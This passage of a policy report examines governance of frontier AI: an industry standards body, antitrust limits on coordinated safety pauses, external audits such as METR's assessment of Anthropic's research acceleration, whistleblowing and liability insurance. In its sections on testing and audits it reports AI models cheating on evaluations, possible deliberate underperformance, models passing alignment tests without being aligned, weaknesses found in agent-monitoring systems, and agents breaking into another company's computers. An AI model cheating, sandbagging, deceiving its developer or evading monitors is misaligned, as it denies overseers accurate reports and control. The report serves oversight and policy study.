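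A standards body also needs independence. Industry funding doesn't necessarily prevent this, since members fund both INPO and FINRA, but lobbying can create a conflict of interest. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill judged that the American Petroleum Institute could not reliably set drilling safety standards while it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. SAFA would do well to leave lobbying to others and adopt the majority-independent board that Hassabis suggested.

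Finally, an AI body has to work much faster than its predecessors. INPO can inspect a plant every two years because a reactor changes slowly. Robinson describes the time between model generations as "measured in weeks", so a 30-day review could take up much of that time. SAFA would need continuing access to developers' work to avoid starting over with each new model.

### Would large firms write rules to keep others out?

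Days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times reported that he objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. 李 found similar worries within the industry, especially about developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

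Rules can exclude competitors without mentioning them. An audit that costs every company the same is a small expense for Google but a large one for a startup. A requirement to monitor every use of a model would rule out publishing its weights, because a developer cannot watch what happens on other people's computers. If the founders choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, they also choose which competitors have to wait for approval.

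Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this problem. It would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and give open-source developers representatives on the board. But a new company would lose the exemption just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders, when they would gain most from delaying it. SAFA has not said whether it would adopt either protection.

A safety standard must exclude some models, because it would be pointless if it never kept a dangerous one off the market. But exclusion should depend on how dangerous the model is, not on the developer's size or business model. If a company can show by another method that its model is equally safe, SAFA should accept the evidence. If an open model is more dangerous because nobody can withdraw it after release, a stricter rule may be justified even though it favours SAFA's founders.

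FINRA's larger members pay higher fees, and its board reserves as many seats for small firms as for large ones, with public members in the majority. Outsiders can comment on most proposed rules before the SEC decides whether to approve them. SAFA could adopt similar protections for its fees, board seats and public comments without waiting for Congress, but it would still have no outside authority to reject a rule that mainly protected its founders.

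## Does competition law allow rivals to coordinate on safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets a company sue rivals that wrote a safety standard to keep it out of the market. But the same law can stop rivals from agreeing to be more careful. In the United States and Europe, it probably allows most of the joint safety work that AI companies do now. An agreement to slow down is much riskier legally, unless a government requires the slowdown.

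Judges and regulators distrust agreements between competitors because customers usually benefit when companies compete. Companies that agree not to compete can all earn more, and they may have a respectable excuse for the agreement. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the equipment it was meant to develop. They had allegedly agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

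### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". US courts apply it in two ways (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). They normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, whatever reasons the companies give. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

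Under the rule of reason, companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would therefore have to show that their agreement improves competition. They might argue that businesses will buy AI agents only if they can trust every developer to meet a common standard. Courts have accepted similar arguments from sports leagues, since teams have to agree on the rules before they can sell a match.

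The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. A private party that wins normally collects three times its losses, so a developer has to worry about lawsuits from its customers and competitors as well as the government.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful by its nature, and authorities do not have to prove the effects of such an agreement. The article mentions agreements that limit "technical development", which could describe a pact to slow AI.

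Unlike companies that have made a *per se* illegal agreement in the United States, companies in Europe can still defend a restriction by object. They have to prove that the agreement meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It leaves real competition in the market.

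If all the leading developers joined a slowdown, they would find the last condition especially hard to meet.

In one European case, competition law allowed carmakers to develop cleaner technology together but not to agree to limit how well each of them used it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, so that none of them would compete to clean it better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their common filler neck or their joint work on dosing software.

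### Five kinds of safety cooperation

The table ranks types of cooperation between AI developers from lowest to highest legal risk. The order of the middle rows is approximate, because the details of an agreement can matter more than its type.

| Cooperation | Why courts might accept or suspect it | How to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability reports | A technical warning reveals little about prices or plans | Warn every affected company |
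| Joint safety research | It produces new knowledge but can expose rivals' secrets | Have an independent laboratory handle unreleased models |
| Common test standards | They help buyers compare models but can shut out competitors | Open the process to outsiders and allow appeals |
| Agreed conditions for release | They affect when products reach customers | Use objective tests and let each company choose its own date |
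| Agreed limits on the pace of development | They resemble an agreement to restrict output | Act independently or under a government requirement |

In every case, companies should keep prices, customer lists and release plans out of the discussion.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that AI companies could share reports on model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents in a similar way. The main antitrust risk is excluding competitors. In Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, members share technical information and get access to a model that other companies cannot use. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis arguing that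 this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act.

A US law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to covered research ventures, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on methods for attacking models to find flaws, or on benchmarks for robustness. But the act applies only to companies carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify.

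Standards are riskier because a company can use one to block a better product. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes, but the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability. The research act also covers bodies that write standards, if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. But it does not protect the companies that take part, so SAFA could qualify for protection while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

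European guidelines favour voluntary standards that anyone can help write. Making a safety standard voluntary makes it legally safer but less effective, and the same is true of agreed conditions for releasing a model. For example, if an independent tester gives each developer only its own results, and each decides alone whether to release its model, the developers keep most of their independence, but none has promised to hold back a dangerous model.

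### Four ways to arrange a pause

Felstead examines the legal risks of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, under which developers stop work on a model, and on similar ones, when it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The scheme comes in four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because Section 1 prohibits agreements and there is none.
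- Developers sign a contract to pause. A court could well treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it outright.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. This may still restrict output, because one company's failed test would stop another's work. But an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
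- A law requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

Anthropic's recent six-week delay is an example of the first version if the company decided on it alone. However, the promises most useful for safety are often conditional. By saying "We will slow down if you do", a company could reassure a rival that would rather be careful but fears falling behind. If the rival accepts, the exchange is also evidence of an agreement.

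OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that the other company would presumably have to agree to accept help. The arrangement might then count as an illegal restriction of output.

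Felstead thinks most other forms of safety cooperation would probably be upheld in court. Companies may still avoid them, because even an investigation that clears them is expensive and distracting.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

When Amodei proposed pacing in September, he wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not think they needed a waiver, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

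Amodei and Lehane may not disagree about the law. Lehane was talking about discussions already under way, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that these appeared to concern safety work rather than a general slowdown. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is legally much harder.

US officials were sceptical about a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted to protect themselves from challengers, though he added that this was his personal opinion.

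The Justice Department was more open to discussion. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was watching the issue "very closely" and might update the 2014 guidance. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, but none had asked. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting antitrust chief, had already said that the department monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Neither official announced an investigation.

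Private plaintiffs moved faster. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

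The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or minutes, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway.

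To win, the consumers would have to show that the companies actually agreed to slow down. That looks difficult, because the replies to Amodei were vague about pace and companies may lawfully reach the same view separately. But the suit came six days after the essay, so developers' fear of litigation has some basis.

By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

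### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | What companies would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general account of what officials consider lawful | Private parties can still sue |
| Advance review | An answer about one specific plan | Officials can later change their minds |
| Statutory exemption | Protection from suits over the conduct it covers | Congress may draw it too widely or too narrowly |
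| Government-run process | Legal cover for restrictions that the government requires or approves | It depends on the government wanting one |

Guidance is the easiest remedy to adopt and change. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Reviving the old guidelines would not settle whether AI developers may coordinate on safety. Their "safety zones" covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, or joint research that faced at least three independent rivals, and a pact among the leading developers would probably meet neither condition. New guidance could address AI directly, and courts might find it persuasive even though it would not bind them.

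A company that wants a more definite answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review. The department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the procedure because a refusal to say would leave them worse off. A plan could also be out of date before the reply arrives. In 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer within seven days about projects related to COVID-19. They could make a similar promise for AI safety.

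Congress has considered a narrow exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. A 2015 law set a precedent by exempting the sharing of information about cyber threats. But the proposal covers only information sharing, so it would not legalise the limits on progress that Amodei wants.

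Felstead suggests amending the research act to also allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and follow a transparent, reviewable process. Congress would have to pass the amendment, and AI legislation has largely stalled there. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may still object.

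The government could also require every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions, which would remove the need for a private agreement. Or it could use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI.

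None of these American measures would bind the European Commission. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101.

### The case against an exemption

Many antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds that existing law leaves more room for joint work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

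One of those experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An exemption would make such abuse harder to punish. AI companies would be tempted to abuse it, because a slowdown could save them billions of dollars in computing costs while protecting the leaders' position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Gomez of Cohere also objects to the leading developers writing rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

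The EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As with the "race to the top", the argument is stronger for faults that customers can see than for harm to outsiders.

The objections apply least to an exemption for sharing warnings about specific dangers, because sharing warnings restricts nobody's products, and most to an exemption for private agreements on pace. The second exemption would let companies decide how fast a whole industry moves, but it would not make them keep to their agreements or bind companies that refused to join. A public rule could hold every company to the same pace, and people outside the industry would have a say in it.

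## How can outsiders check what a company does?

A developer that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have, early enough that a cheating rival can't build much of a lead. Competitors are reluctant to give each other access, so an external evaluator usually does the checking. Amodei calls putting evaluators inside each company the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable.

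With the right records, an outsider can easily check whether a company kept some of its promises, for example by establishing when a training run began or whether a monitoring system was switched on. Establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people discuss auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned only how to pass them. For now, an auditor can be more confident that a company kept its promises than that those promises were enough to make its model safe.

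### Published reports

The simplest check is to read what a company publishes. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the full 186-page report, highlights Anthropic's admission that for eleven months it overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic has also released figures on its own research. Its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for that research went to safety work.

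Readers cannot check how Anthropic decided what counted as safety work, or whether that week was typical. A published figure is still useful because an investigator can later compare it with internal records. Publishing has few drawbacks for a company beyond the staff time, some legal exposure and whatever its rivals can learn from the report.

### Tests of a finished model

An outside tester can give models from different companies the same tasks. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The developer gives the tester early access and free use of the model, and perhaps accepts a short delay.

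Test scores can be misleading because a model may cheat or do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR looked for both in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review revealed many cases of cheating but suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so even this test of a finished model relied partly on what the developer told METR.

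The tests are becoming less useful. rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, which means models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's staff have a similar problem with public models. A test before release also comes too late for anything the company has already done with the model internally.

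### Audits of documents and staff

An auditor who can read internal documents and question staff can also find faults in a company's reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were unlikely to undermine human control. But the reviewers thought their methods would have failed against a developer that tried to game them.

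Later reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's access let it confirm problems that a reader of the public report might only have suspected.

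Auditors can test safeguards too. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

The company still decides which documents to hand over and which questions are in scope, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. It also has to trust the auditor with its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

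### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing audit so far measured how fast a company's research was moving, which is what a pacing agreement would limit. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from mid-August to late October 2026, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic, which METR called unprecedented. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

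METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

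METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, though it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

Neither public tests nor staff opinion would have given this answer. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models outscored everything it had made public, and thezvi notes that without them one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving only twice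 as fast, unless most of the gain in individual productivity is lost before it leads to a better model.

#### The August risk report

Under Anthropic's safety policy, two years of progress in one year counts as an early warning. In its public August report, the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". When METR did the calculation with Anthropic's private data, it got 1.97. The public statement was true on that figure, but readers could not have known how close the company was to its threshold.

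METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and the models it expected to build next.

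#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier METR exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

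Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This fear is reasonable, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

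The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast, after allowing for the much larger training run behind one model in the series, Mythos. A larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but Ord could make his objection because the scores were public, and outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence in the same way.

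A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full version and publish its own verdict. Rivals in a pacing agreement would need to know how fast Anthropic was moving, but not the details. METR told them the speed while keeping the causes secret. However, its review covered only one company and took eleven weeks.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator stays after the report is finished. On 15 October, about a month after Amodei promised such access, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture.

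Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None named |
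| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

The embedded team has better terms than METR had for its November assessment. Anthropic can now demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic has therefore kept the main part of its promise, after some bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

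OpenAI had not got as far as Anthropic. Altman had promised the same kind of access in September, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described it as a promise in mid-October. A week later METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the test, but it was a short audit rather than the work of an embedded team.

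Evaluators embedded in a company can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report, and they can ask questions at the time. When OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that a test could continue despite an alert, an embedded evaluator who knew of it could have asked them why.

But six people can see only a little of what a frontier developer does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but banks get many more examiners. In 2012, The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the investment office that lost the bank about $6 billion that year. An embedded team probably needs to choose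 for itself where to look and change that choice often.

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Banking regulators try to limit this by rotating their examiners.

### When the company chooses its auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it. The company may also drop a strict auditor and look for a lenient one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them.

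METR avoids some of the conflict of interest by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies, and it could lose both after an unwelcome finding. Its criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that this risk has not silenced it so far. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a greater conflict. Since late 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to help other businesses adopt Claude, so it gains when customers trust the model.

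The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which a random group of factories was assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the emissions limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

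The experiment changed several things at once, so it did not isolate the effect of assignment. The second team could also measure a smokestack again. AI auditors often have nothing comparable to measure, so a lenient judgment is harder to expose.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The company could not pick a lenient auditor | It needs a pool of qualified auditors |
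| Ratings of evaluators | A lenient auditor would lose its reputation | Major accidents are too rare to show who was right |
| Accreditation | Every auditor would meet a minimum standard | A company could still choose the most lenient one that qualifies |
| Public funding | Auditors would not need the company's money | They would still need its cooperation |
| A duty to publish | A company could not bury a bad finding | Secrets would still need redacting |

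Anthropic combined three of these remedies in the legislation it proposed in June 2026. Each large frontier developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. Some US bills would go further and have the state license private verification organisations.

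A rule to stop AI developers from shopping for lenient evaluators would have to cover how they dismiss evaluators as well as how they first choose them. One model is the US stock-market rule that a listed company changing its financial auditor must announce the change within days and disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. If AI developers had to do the same, they could still dismiss a strict evaluator, but investors and regulators would ask why.

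Assigning auditors to companies deals with the conflict of interest most directly. Ratings would work better if a second team repeated some audits, as in Gujarat. Both could start without a law. SAFA could assign auditors to its members and pay the auditors from a common fund, as long as the members did not control the assignments.

### Too few evaluators

These checks only work if enough people are qualified to do them. Each of the Accord's six signatories must hire an auditor by 31 December, but so far one organisation, METR, has done much of the deepest work. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If METR has a blind spot, all five reviews could contain the same mistake.

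Evaluators have to understand how frontier models are trained and how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. People with those skills can usually earn more working for developers than for outside evaluators. New evaluation organisations could start with narrower work, as SecureBio has done with biological risks.

AI tools can do some of the reading, and will have to, because Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The company's monitors passed about 50 cases a week to human staff. Evaluators could check a sample of those cases, and of the ones the monitors dismissed, without trying to follow every agent. But if they use the developer's own model for this, they are relying on the system they are meant to assess.

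### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Problems also arise between audits, and employees are often the first to see them. According to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, an expert group advising California recommended whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, alongside outside evaluation, in March 2025. The group pointed to the tobacco and energy industries, which had tried to undermine evidence of their products' risks.

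Employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and sometimes a great deal of money. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer who happens to discover the same danger has less protection. Embedded evaluators could help, because employees could raise a concern with them before deciding whether to go to the authorities.

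A whistleblower may have seen only some of the evidence, or may be wrong. A report is best treated as a reason to investigate, and someone with access then has to do so.

Incident reporting requires a company to tell outsiders when something goes wrong. A useful scheme defines what counts as an incident, sets a deadline and includes near-misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control counts as critical only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack that only damages another company's computers could therefore fall outside the definition.

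Developers also fear that regulators will use their reports against them, as California has done with OpenAI's disclosures. American aviation has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s by letting pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI scheme could likewise protect companies that promptly report near-misses, while leaving them liable for the harm they cause to others.

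## What can liability and insurance do?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It gives a developer a reason to prevent an accident even when no auditor or regulator has thought of the risk. It works best for accidents that the developer could afford to pay for. Insurance could extend liability to somewhat larger accidents and bring in an outside party with its own money at stake. But insurers do not sell frontier developers nearly enough cover for a catastrophe.

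### How liability works

OpenAI and Hugging Face had no contract to settle who would pay when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by early September, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS. A victim without a contract can still sue under tort law, which covers harm between strangers.

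Courts apply one of two main rules. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the firm took too little care, which in theory means that it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that in practice courts mostly compare the firm with the rest of its industry. If every developer leaves its internal tests unmonitored, a victim may struggle to show that any one developer was negligent.

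Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for worthwhile precautions itself, including ones no court has heard of. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which US courts already impose strict liability.

Neither rule does much to stop free riding on safety research, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

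### When the loss is larger than the firm

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, so halving the chance would save it $500 million a year. But the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so halving the chance would save it just $5 million a year. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. It would turn down a precaution that halved the chance for $6 million a year, although the public would gain from that precaution at any price below $500 million.

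Suppose a law makes the developer insure the first $50 billion of any loss. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $50 million a year. Halving the chance of disaster would cut that premium by $25 million. The developer would also still lose its own $10 billion in a disaster, because the uninsured $950 billion of damage would bankrupt it.

| What the developer has at stake | Yearly value to it of halving the chance | Share of the benefit to society |
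|---|---|---|
| Its own $10 billion | $5 million | 1% |
| Its own $10 billion and the premium on $50 billion of cover | $30 million | 6% |
| The whole $1 trillion | $500 million | 100% |

Compulsory insurance makes the developer willing to spend six times as much on prevention, but most of the gap remains. This result holds only if the insurer can tell when the chance has halved. If it cannot, the premium stays the same and the developer again saves only $5 million. The example also assumes more cover than anyone sells. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most that one company can buy at about $20 billion, which would reduce the premium saving to $10 million.

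The same paper assessed which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases, and both have grown a great deal since. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy was not the industry's main problem. But a company that caused a $1 trillion loss might be unable to raise the money to cover it, even if it was worth more than that beforehand.

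A court could also punish carelessness before it leads to a disaster. Noema proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Suppose the carelessness in the example also causes a minor accident one year in five. A punitive award of $5 billion each time would cost the developer an average of $1 billion a year, which equals the expected annual loss to society from the disaster. But a judge would have to infer the chance of a disaster from an accident that did little harm. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

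### How insurers change behaviour

Insurance can make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers lose money when their customers become careless, so they make each customer pay part of every loss and use the tools below to keep it careful. Advocates of regulation by insurance hope that these tools will more than offset the moral hazard.

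| Tool | Example | What an insurer needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | A nuclear insurer adjusts each plant's premium to an engineering score | Records of past losses, or tests that predict future ones |
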